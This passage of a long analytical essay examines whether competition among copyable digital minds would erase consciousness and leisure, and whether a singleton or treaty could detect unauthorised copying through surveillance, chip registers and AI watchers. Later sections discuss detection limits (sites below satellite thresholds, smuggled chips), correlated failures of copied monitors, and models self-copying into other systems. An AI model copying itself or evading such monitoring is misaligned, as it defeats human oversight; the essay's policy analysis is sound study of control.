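The formula is most useful for showing how confident an optimist must be. To bring the bound below 1 percent without changing the other two figures, the optimist would have to be almost 98 percent sure of a world government. Someone equally confident in all three conditions would have to give each about a 78 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had failed. That qualification matters because the failures are probably correlated. A world too distrustful to form a government may also be too distrustful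 to keep a treaty, so the treaty's chance of failure should be higher once world government has failed.

The bound leaves out cases in which one of the conditions holds but competition wins anyway. In the example, at least one condition holds about 75 percent of the time. If competition still won in a third of those cases, its total probability of winning would rise from 25 to 50 percent. Assadi adds that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of one's choices, which coordination cannot guarantee.

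Other omitted factors would lower the figure. Humanity may die out or lose control to AI first, and Assadi notes that the result should then be multiplied by the chance of avoiding those outcomes. A 20 percent chance of such a disaster would reduce 25 percent to 20 percent. Unchecked competition might also happen to produce a future people would have chosen, in which case the product of the three chances is no longer a strict lower bound. The formula also doesn't measure how bad an evolutionary future would be, a question Assadi leaves open.

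### When a treaty is a singleton

Assadi treats world government and a strong treaty as separate conditions, but he admits the line between them may be fuzzy. He can't say whether the United States was one state or many from 1781 to 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined the former colonies. A similar worldwide confederation would be equally hard to classify.

The classification matters less on Bostrom's definition, because the agency at the top can take almost any form. His examples include a stable alliance of leading powers. He even allows that if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, the cultures and their values together could count as an agency.

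Bostrom reaches the alliance by what he calls a detour, in which he imagines efficient minds and eudaemonic ones going to war over resources. He doubts that the less efficient kind must eventually die out, as ecology would suggest, because both kinds would probably be found on every side, in alliances that shifted as the war went on. Unlike human allies, advanced minds might also be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and fix their motives. Rival coalitions would then compete for minds that hadn't yet joined, and some eudaemonic minds would make good deals with the coalition that went on to win. Their partners couldn't abandon them after the victory, so they would be safe forever.

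This depends on when the minds commit. A eudaemonic mind can bargain with its support while the outcome is uncertain and that support might decide it. If it waits until one coalition is clearly winning, it has little to offer. It also needs proof that its partners' motives are fixed, the same problem illustrated by the contest with the inspection software. Bostrom counts the resulting alliance as a singleton, and he would rather people set one up without the war.

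In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested one way a treaty could create a singleton. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, uploads might set up a constitutional system, governed by majority vote, with ultimate control over what all computers could do.

Much of the dispute over whether the world needs a singleton or only a treaty is therefore about how to define a singleton. A treaty that covered every power, lasted forever and could stop any member from breaking it would have the powers Bostrom asks for, at least if it also covered matters such as tax and territory. A treaty that members could leave at will wouldn't be a singleton, but it couldn't permanently control selection either. The hard case is a permanent treaty on a narrow subject, such as a worldwide tax on copying, enforced by machines, with states running everything else. Such a treaty might solve the problem without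 controlling enough to meet Bostrom's definition, although the least intrusive singletons he describes are close to it.

In 1994, Hanson named agreements among many countries as an alternative to world government. Bostrom could also count such agreements as a singleton if they were strong enough.

Strong defence, unlike a world government or a treaty, involves no common decisions. If a thousand groups were each perfectly safe from the others, each could control evolution within its own borders with no agency above them. That would be an exception to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution.

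The choice between a treaty and a world government also matters for reasons other than its effect on selection. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, no healthier society remains outside to copy, flee to or ask for help. Under a treaty, states might keep their own courts, armies and ways of life, and Assadi suggests that treaties may be more promising to promote than a world government. But a treaty is safer partly because states can leave it, and machines that nobody could switch off would keep enforcing it even if it turned out to be bad.

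## Would selection remove consciousness and leisure?

A trait that doesn't put minds at a competitive disadvantage needs no world government, treaty or impregnable border to protect it from selection. Bostrom assumes, but does not show, that fitness-maximising minds would spread faster than eudaemonic ones. Whether they would depends on what consciousness, rest, play and an undivided mind do for a worker, and on whether something that uses fewer resources could do the same.

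Selection could make conscious minds rare even if consciousness required only a little more hardware. Suppose two designs of mind do equally good work, but the conscious one needs slightly more hardware, so its numbers grow by a factor of 1.98 every ten days while the other's double. If they start in equal numbers, there will be half as many conscious minds as unconscious ones in just under two years, and one for every 39 after ten years. If both designs need the same amount of hardware, the ratio stays the same. If the conscious design needs less, selection makes it more common.

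### What consciousness does

According to global workspace theory, a mind consists of many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that makes it available to all of them. If this is right, consciousness accompanies a particular way of organising information, and selection will keep consciousness for as long as that organisation is worth the resources it uses.

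*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tested whether a small language model uses such a workspace. One of its modules can read who holds each object and another can read where each person is, and they can communicate only through the workspace. To work out where the football is, the model has to combine these two facts. Four trained versions answered 98 percent of such questions correctly, and switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points.

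He and Wu then replaced the first module's message with one from a different story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the new one, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module only passes on an answer worked out elsewhere, the model should answer "kitchen". If the module takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own memory, the model should answer "hospital", which it did 97 percent of the time.

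A model this small is poor evidence about experience, but it helps show when a workspace is useful. When He and Wu let a single module read all the records, the trained model hardly used its broadcast. Two other models that differed only in their training data were equally accurate, though one combined information as the theory requires and the other just relayed it. A customer who pays for correct answers would have no reason to prefer the model that combined information. Modules could also combine information by messaging each other directly, without a general broadcast. So a workspace may be worth having when specialists hold different pieces of knowledge, but even then a competitor might manage without one.

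If integrated information theory is right, however, uploading people to ordinary computers might itself remove their consciousness, leaving none for competition among uploads to remove. On this theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so two systems that do the same things can differ in what they experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with three tiny systems that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but have different causal structures. By the same reasoning, a digital computer could in principle emulate anything a conscious human does and experience nothing, or nothing much like what a human experiences.

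*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends this view and adds that settling the matter will depend on how well each theory explains consciousness in humans, not on more sophisticated AI.

Engineers might instead build hardware with the right causal structure, and its price would then matter. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example by Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and Christof Koch. They compare a simple system that has some integrated information with an equivalent system that has none but needs more components. If components were the main expense, selection would favour the integrated system. But hardware designed to be conscious would have to compete on price with general-purpose computers, which are cheap partly because factories make them in huge numbers.

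A third possibility is epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity with no effects of its own. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that natural selection acts only on the outward results of cognition. It would therefore keep or discard the process that produces consciousness only because of that process's other effects. Consciousness might last forever, or the next round of upgrades might end it without any change in output.

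Many biologists reject this view because consciousness evolved. As *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* puts it, consciousness must have effects if evolution is to explain it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* mentions that consciousness may instead have persisted by chance or as a side effect of something useful, such as a complex brain, but adds that nobody has a definitive answer yet.

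Even if consciousness was useful to animals, it may not be the most efficient way to do the same work in software. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* describes conscious processing as slow, prone to error and limited to one or a few messages at a time, while the nonconscious system handles many at once. A digital worker might do better without consciousness if it did one narrow job forever, but perhaps not if it kept meeting new problems.

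The best current reason to expect consciousness to survive concerns workers of the second kind. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report led by Google DeepMind, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) list the features that computational theories associate with consciousness, including a model of the world, a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The same features should help a system notice that it is in unfamiliar territory and change its approach, so competition to build more general AI may also produce stronger candidates for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their report. The argument also gives little reason to expect consciousness to survive in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, because a specialised module doesn't need to be general.

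Chandaria and colleagues also show how much the estimated probability that today's language models are conscious depends on one's theory of consciousness. They sort theories into five levels, according to whether consciousness depends on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, a living body, or a body's interaction with its surroundings. With equal weight on each level, the probability is about 40 percent on an optimistic reading of the evidence and 0.5 percent on a sceptical one. The optimistic figure rises to 79 percent if most of the weight goes on behaviour and computation, and falls to 10 percent if most goes on the two levels that require a body.

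Chandaria and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, so these figures only illustrate a method. Still, they suggest that a society of digital minds could go through everything Bostrom fears without its members agreeing on whether they had lost anything.

### Rest, and copies that start out rested

Leisure is easier to study because employers can measure output. AEI (2025) cites the economist John Pencavel, who found that output per hour drops steeply after about 50 hours a week and that hours beyond 55 to 60 reduce total output. If that were true of digital workers, competition would preserve their evenings off, but it might not preserve much other leisure. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which an undemanding five-minute break raised productivity by 7.12 percent, while lunch breaks lowered it because workers needed time to get back into the task.

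The limit on hours may also vary. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Either employers spent decades paying for hours that reduced output, or Pencavel's limit didn't apply to these men. If it didn't apply, the limit depends on the job and the conditions, and digital workers might have a higher one.

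*Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, describes how copying could get around fatigue. An uploaded surgeon gets one good night's sleep and is then copied. The copy operates until it gets tired, and then the employer deletes it and starts the rested version again.

The review quotes figures from Hanson that allow a rough estimate of the gain from replacing tired workers with fresh copies. Performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. A surgeon who works for an hour then needs six minutes off, and averages about 88 percent of full performance over the 66 minutes. If the surgeon also sleeps eight hours in every 24 while the hardware keeps running, the average falls to 59 percent. Using a fresh copy every hour instead gives an average of 97 percent.

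But deleting a copy also deletes everything it has learned. In a comment on Caplan's review at Econlib, Hanson points out that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. If each copy has to spend more than about 24 minutes of each hour reading its predecessor's notes and writing some for its successor, the employer would do better to let one surgeon work, rest and sleep. The notes would take far less time than that for separate operations, but might take more for a long research project.

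In the introduction to his book Age of Em, Hanson forecasts that most ems will work hard for half or more of their waking hours. At any one time, most will be *spurs*, copies that an em splits off for a task of several hours, after which they end or retire to a much slower speed. He adds that most ems will remember plenty of recent leisure.

However, many copies can remember the same holiday. In one of Alexander's examples, an em goes on holiday every day and each morning makes a thousand copies of itself, which work for 24 hours and are gone by the next day. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but 1,000 of every 1,001 days lived are spent at work. The holidays survive competition because they keep the copies cheerful and the employer pays for only one person to take them.

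### Art and play as proof of quality

Selection can favor an activity that produces nothing if it impresses the right people. Bostrom observes that our Pleistocene ancestors already did many useless things, so modern wealth and contraception can't explain why people dance, joke or throw parties. One explanation is that these activities display hidden qualities in a way that is hard to fake, since only someone with energy and wit to spare can keep a party entertained. If digital minds also needed to prove hidden qualities, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive as evidence of those qualities.

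Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. This isn't decisive, because displays can serve other purposes. States, for example, have built road systems and gone to the Moon partly for prestige.

Cheap inspection is the bigger threat to showing off. A bank deciding on a loan checks the applicant's statements rather than the price of their watch. Auditors might one day examine a mind directly and certify what it can do, for a fraction of what a display costs. An employer could also look up how thousands of an upload's other copies had done in the same job. But Hanson expects ems to guard against the theft of copies of their minds and to hide their feelings from outsiders, so strangers might still have to judge by appearances. On balance, he predicts that ems will invest less in showing off than we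 do, and that what they show off will include their abilities and their loyalty to a team.

Finally, the displays that survive may not be worth having. When displays serve as proof, selection favours those that use a lot of resources and are hard to fake. Music sometimes fits that description, but so does destroying property. Bostrom's example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest whose chiefs competed for status by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth, including by burning blankets.

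### When it pays to split a mind

If specialised modules do everything better, they will displace whole minds even if consciousness and rest are useful. Coase's reasoning about firms helps show when that would happen. Buying from outside has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing the contract, so a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it.

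An upload deciding whether to rent a module would face the same choice. It saves money by renting if

p + t < c,

where p is the module's price, t is the cost of handing over the work and checking the result, and c is the cost of doing the job itself. Suppose an upload can do its accounts for $10, while a module charges $4 and the handover costs $1. Renting saves $5. But suppose the job consists of a thousand small steps, and the upload has to use its own judgement between them. If each handover costs one cent, renting comes to $14, and the upload should do the work itself. Minds should therefore split where their parts exchange little information and stay whole where they exchange a lot.

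Bostrom expects handovers to become much easier once engineers can copy modules at will and send signals between brains at high speed. But easy copying could also reduce the need for handovers, because an upload could buy the best arithmetic module once and install it, as people buy calculators. The upload would then still be a whole mind with one better part, though it might eventually replace all its other parts too.

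People can't yet separate a mind's intellect from its self-awareness. When a commenter on Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed without stopping the rest from working. The commenter replied that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would understand it far better than we do, and would have an endless supply of copies to experiment on.

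According to global workspace theory, a colony of modules that shared a workspace might well be conscious. Consciousness would be more likely to disappear if each module dealt only with its own customer under a separate contract, and no information was broadcast to all the modules.

### Would it be good to be an em?

Hanson thinks em lives could be well worth living. Ems have no hunger, illness or pain unless they want them, their virtual surroundings are spectacular, and they descend from people who love their jobs. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson tells readers tempted to fight this future to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents, and to listen to what they would criticise about our era.

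This is good advice for anyone inclined to dismiss unfamiliar lives, but the residents wouldn't be impartial, because employers would have copied the people who liked the arrangement and not those who hated it. The residents' approval would be good evidence that they were content, but much weaker evidence that the change had been for the better.

Caplan isn't convinced that ems would be content, or even conscious. In his summary for Econlib (2016), he asks why a mere simulation should be conscious, and adds that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". He expects employers to treat them as slaves. In a post on Bet On It, he argues that, moral and legal barriers aside, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they don't know how much each worker can do. With ems, employers could find out by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death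 incentives. They could then demand the same performance from every other copy under threat of horrible pain.

Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and that nobody would expect torture to improve the work of today's few hundred most productive people. This is a strong answer for ems who design things or persuade clients, but it is less reassuring about the drab, repetitive work in Bostrom's second scenario. Caplan weakens his own case in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, where he says that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. By that logic, employers who could choose whom to copy would seldom need torture.

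To measure how much the two economists disagreed, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan concluded that about 80 percent of it was wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations as misread or irrelevant, and counts 12 disagreements in the other 19. Half of those came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, with no real personalities or preferences.

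Hanson and Caplan both accept that competition would select the most productive minds, but they disagree about whether those minds would be robot-like, which is a question of fact. Hanson says he read dozens of articles on productivity and found nothing to suggest that robot-like people make the best workers in modern jobs, and he asks Caplan for a single example. The evidence supports Hanson as long as ems closely resemble living people. Whether ems are conscious is also a question of fact, but it can't be answered by studying productivity.

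Caplan sees a further problem if ems turn out to be like people. Many generations of ems would pass in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, he puts the chance for the whole year at around 40 percent. If ems were more like us, it would be easier to see value in their lives, but they might also be more dangerous to everyone else. Hanson answers that he offered readers a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

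Alexander worries more about what employers would do to ems after copying them. He expects employers to suppress ems' sexual desire almost at once, use the equivalent of stimulants to stop their attention from wandering, and take control of their reward centres. An em could then be perfectly happy and never want to think about anything except its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this and an economy without people, where algorithms run both the banks and the companies they lend to, and the companies make goods only for one another. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness.

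In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. He argues that breaks make people more productive whatever their motivation, a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and friendship help people work together. But he limits this claim to the early em era and offers no assurances about the long term. A commenter on the post says that if someone later invented an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power, companies would gladly switch to it, and its inventors could earn a share of a whole industry's wages. How far such trimming would go depends on how much of a human mind engineers could remove without harming its work, which nobody knows yet.

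Hanson and Alexander would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Suppose ems are conscious, cheerful and glad to work eighteen hours a day, because employers copied only people who feel that way. Alexander admits that this is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but he asks whether people may still defend their own values, however provincial and arbitrary. Hanson replies that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, so we can hardly deny that ems like them have value. He has a point about each individual life. But people admire workaholics in a world with many other kinds of people, and it doesn't follow that they should be content with a world of only workaholics.

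## Could one power detect and stop unauthorised copying?

If people decided that a world of only workaholics wasn't good enough, a singleton or the parties to a strong treaty could limit which minds may copy themselves and how often. They would then have to find unauthorised copies, wherever they were running, before there were too many to stop, and keep doing so for as long as anyone had a reason to make them.

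Ordinary policing doesn't have to meet such a standard. A city can live indefinitely with a police force that solves a third of its burglaries, but a single illegal copy that gets away can make more copies. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who loses one copy to pirates and ends up with millions of copies working as slaves in hidden places. He expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid about this, and some might want a skull that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in. Such precautions would help an enforcer, but they wouldn't stop minds that want to be copied.

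Whether a hidden population grows depends on how fast it spreads and how fast inspectors find it. Suppose each hidden site sets up another every 100 days on average, and inspectors close each site after an average of 50 days. Each site then founds an average of half a successor before it closes, so the hidden population dies out even though inspectors don't close sites immediately. If inspectors take 200 days, each site founds two successors on average. In the simplest model, where sites are founded and closed at random at constant rates, a population that starts from one site has a 50 percent chance of dying out early by luck and a 50 percent chance of growing until it runs out of hardware. If ten such populations start independently, the chance that all of them die out is about one in a thousand.

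The enforcer therefore has to close sites faster than they spread, though it doesn't have to catch every copier immediately. If inspectors in one country were too slow, sites could keep spreading from there to every other country.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers technologies that could let a few people, or even one, devastate civilisation. He contrasts them with dangers like global warming, where a few polluters can evade enforcement without causing disaster because dangerous emissions take a long time to build up. A single person who released a sufficiently deadly engineered virus could kill billions, so the police would have to intercept virtually every attempt. Hidden copying lies somewhere between the two, because one illegal copy does little harm but can multiply like a virus.

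Bostrom illustrates such policing with an imagined *High-tech Panopticon*. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to a monitoring station. A human officer there can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until investigators need them. Both AI systems and people monitor the officers.

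Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He thinks the system might pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. He does not estimate what it would have cost when he wrote.

AI makes a price like that conceivable. If each human watcher could follow ten people at once and worked eight hours a day, watching eight billion people around the clock would take 2.4 billion watchers, even with no days off. Software needs no shifts or wages, and nobody has to persuade it that the policy is right. Past rulers depended on large numbers of police, soldiers and informers, who could refuse orders, take bribes or change sides. A government that could do without them would be free of one of the oldest limits on what it can enforce,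 which makes a singleton more feasible but also more dangerous.

The tags would be less useful against digital minds than against people. Bostrom argues that the authorities wouldn't need to break any codes, because the tags would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But a mind running on a server can't wear a tag and doesn't need a keyboard or screen. The tags would help only as long as people were involved in buying, housing and powering the machines. Human officers would also be too slow. In the hour an officer spends reviewing a recording, an em running a thousand times faster than a person experiences about 42 days.

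Every state would also have to take part. Bostrom writes that if one person could cause such a pandemic, it would be unacceptable for any country to opt out, even to protect its citizens' privacy.

### Watching the hardware

Every digital mind runs on hardware, so an enforcer could watch machines instead of people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as a way to prevent smarter-than-human AI, and the same controls would also affect copying. He points out that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce, but advanced chips are extremely hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them.

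Chips could have built-in controls, like those that make a stolen phone unusable. A chip with a secret key could sign replies to messages from a station at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the station sending its message, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop after a licensed amount of computation until it receives a new licence. Aguirre argues that none of this requires mass surveillance, because only a handful of companies would have to cooperate, and the chips needn't reveal the data or models on them.

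Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. They divide the job into three parts: making sure registered chips obey the rules, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think inspectors could manage the first part, if necessary by cutting the power to a whole site. They are also fairly confident that new chips could be tracked, partly because only three firms make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

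Finding undeclared chips is the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one study, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and those near that threshold use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

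*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that inspectors should track chips rather than buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests rewarding and protecting whistleblowers and keeping a record of who has held each chip, both of which could work even for small clusters. It also suggests checking building designs for undeclared rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

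Tracking new chips would limit hidden copying, because a population that can't get more hardware can't keep doubling. Suppose a million out of 20 million chips are hidden when a register begins, and no new ones leak out. If the registered stock then doubles every year, the hidden share falls from 5 percent to less than 0.2 percent in five years, even if the enforcer finds none of the hidden chips and none of them wears out. The hidden population couldn't outgrow the enforcer. This is the best reason to think that one power could control copying, at least while minds depend on chips that few factories can make.

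The register would have to cover rivals as well as allies. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after an inspector finds a violation. If inspectors find a site but can't close it because it belongs to a state with nuclear weapons, the site can keep growing.

### How many minds a small site could run

The number of minds a hidden site could run depends on how efficient its hardware is. Hanson describes an upload with a body seven millimetres tall and a brain that runs about 260 times faster than a person's on 16 watts. A million of these brains would need 16 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre first, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That much power could run about 65 million of Hanson's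 uploads, and at 260 times human speed they would do as much thinking in a year as about 17 billion people.

A site with a million of these uploads would still be large enough for satellites to find. But a one-megawatt site, which is far too small for satellites to detect reliably, could run 62,500 of them and do as much thinking as 16 million people.

However, Hanson's figure assumes computers made of tiny mechanical parts, which nobody can build yet. He assumed that a brain running at ordinary speed needs 10^15 instructions per second. An H100 performs roughly that many operations per second and, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, draws about a kilowatt. A million uploads at that speed would therefore need about 1,000 megawatts with H100s, nearly all of New Carlisle's power. On Hanson's hardware they would need about 60 kilowatts, if power falls in proportion to speed. This comparison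 makes present chips look better than they are, because Hanson also assumed more than a thousand times as much fast memory per brain as an H100 has.

Better chips might thus make a population that nobody could hide today very hard to find, and better software could do the same. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, minds that needed 1,000 megawatts would need only 10 after about five years. Uploads might improve more slowly, because engineers could make them without understanding how they work, but that reason wouldn't apply to AI minds.

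Greater efficiency also helps the enforcer. A hidden group with a thousandth as much hardware as everyone else can run about a thousandth as many minds, however efficient the hardware becomes. Efficiency therefore makes it easier for the group to hide but no easier for it to overtake everyone else, provided the group can't obtain more machines.

That condition may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't make advanced AI chips today and probably won't be able to for years. But as minds need less computation, simpler factories would be enough. If people could build Hanson's mechanical computers, they might not need ASML's machines at all. And if minds could run well on consumer devices, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, the enforcer would have to watch almost every device on Earth. Controlling hardware would then require the mass surveillance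 that Aguirre hopes to avoid.

### What governments enforce now

Nobody enforces a limit on copying minds, but the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, mentions an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 2 percent of the 20.2 million chips counted worldwide. A leak of that size might be acceptable in a policy meant to slow a rival, but under a ban on copying it could supply hardware for hundreds of thousands of minds, if each needed one chip.

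The export controls are an imperfect test of the newer proposals, because the law did not require those chips to report where they were. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking where exported chips are. This could be location signals from the chips, inspections, or statements from companies. In November, negotiators were still working on including the bill in the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and that any inspections it chose would have to be periodic but would not have to be unannounced.

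The chip industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this.

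If Foster is right, political will may be scarcer than technology. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary had not carried out a crackdown on suspected chip smuggling, although the president had approved it three times that year. But the Commerce Department tightened the rules a few days later. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes limits on sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and a licence requirement for five more countries.

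International cooperation is less advanced. In November 2026, ten countries signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). China did not sign, nor did the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Still, outsiders can learn a good deal about a rival's large sites without its help. Epoch AI, whose database *AI data centers* (2026) draws on satellite images and permits, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

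American rules for AI models are looser than those for chips. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised internal controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, the kind of access an AI would need to copy itself elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An enforcer that relied on these pledges would learn only what the companies agreed to show it.

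Companies keep releasing models that anyone can download, and no later law can recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best publicly available closed model reached the same score as a given downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out. If lags stayed this short, a government that wanted to license minds of a certain ability would have only a few months between their first sale and the release of an equivalent that anyone could keep.

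A coordinating power could forbid the release of open models in advance, but the United States has so far chosen not to. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the chief technology officer of the company, which promotes open models, writes that Washington debated banning them and decided against it.

Hardware control can still work when models are downloadable, because a model file does nothing until someone runs it. A register of chips could limit how many copies ran at once, but it couldn't make a type of mind extinct, since one surviving file would be enough to restore it whenever control lapsed.

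### Watchers that are copies too

Only fast software can keep up with fast minds, so the enforcer would need a large population of its own AIs to watch them. This might be practical, because if each watcher could supervise 100 minds of its own size and speed, the watchers would take up about 1 percent of the hardware.

The greater difficulty is that watchers able to understand what digital minds are doing may themselves be digital minds. If so, the power would be employing millions of copies that only watch, when it set out to prevent a world where minds only work and never enjoy themselves. It could give the watchers time off or try to build ones that feel nothing, but nobody knows how to check whether a watcher feels anything. Many simple jobs, such as confirming a chip's location, wouldn't require a mind.

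Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a watcher misses one illegal site in ten. If three watchers err independently, all three will miss only one site in a thousand. If they are copies, they may all miss the same one in ten, so the second and third would add almost nothing. An enforcer could avoid this by using watchers of different designs from different makers. These varied watchers might not stay loyal to the enforcer for long, but identical watchers could all turn against it at once.

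Aguirre suggests that chips could require permission from several governors rather than one. Suppose there are five, and a licence needs the signatures of any three. If each governor has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least three do is less than 1 percent. But if all five depend on copies of the same AI, and that AI has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five become corrupt together is also 10 percent.

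### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon or judge whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers overall. He accepts that better surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed everything they did was recorded might also become more guarded and conventional.

The forum post *Singleton* goes further and counts a stable worldwide tyranny, sustained by mass surveillance, as an existential risk in its own right, because it would permanently limit what humanity could become. But the post suggests, from an informal look at history, that dictatorships aren't very stable, and recalls that surveillance in Britain brought neither the repression critics feared nor the fall in crime supporters promised. This offers limited comfort, because a singleton with AI watchers, unlike past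 dictators, would have no foreign rivals and no need for human police.

Digital minds would have more to fear than the people wearing Bostrom's tags. A chip that stops when its licence runs out is a sensible precaution if it runs a tool, but if it runs a person, whoever issues the licences can suspend that person by not renewing one. A government could suspend dissidents this way without arresting them or putting them on trial. Requiring several governors to agree before anyone could withhold a licence would protect dissidents, but it would also make illegal copies harder to stop. Requiring three signatures to start a new copy and four to switch one off would separate these powers but slow enforcement.

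Other proposed safeguards include letting citizens watch the government as closely as it watches them, strong protection for free speech, and a federal structure. *Singleton* cautions that a safeguard settles whether to support a world government only if that government would be too dangerous without it and safe enough with it.

Privacy protections would also restrict what the power could achieve. Aguirre's chips could report how much they compute without revealing what they run. The enforcer could then limit the total number of minds, but it could not tell which of them were conscious or took any leisure. To favour those minds, it would have to look inside them or rely on what their owners declared.

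Bostrom raises the possibility of building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a danger appears. He argues that such a system would take years to build, while a discovery that let anyone cause mass destruction might leave only days to react. He concedes that even an idle system makes oppression more likely. The case for building the most intrusive parts early is weaker for copying, because a hidden population of digital minds needs time and hardware to grow. A register of chips is more urgent, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before the register exists.

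## What past attempts to freeze technology or competition show

No government has yet tried to restrain a population of copyable minds, but rulers, guilds, churches and groups of states have tried to restrain weapons, trade, machines and medical techniques. Why these freezes ended matters for Bostrom's thesis. A singleton has no rivals, so it would avoid the usual cause of failure if the freezes mostly ended because outsiders who ignored them grew stronger. Having no rivals would help it much less if the freezes failed from within.

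### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

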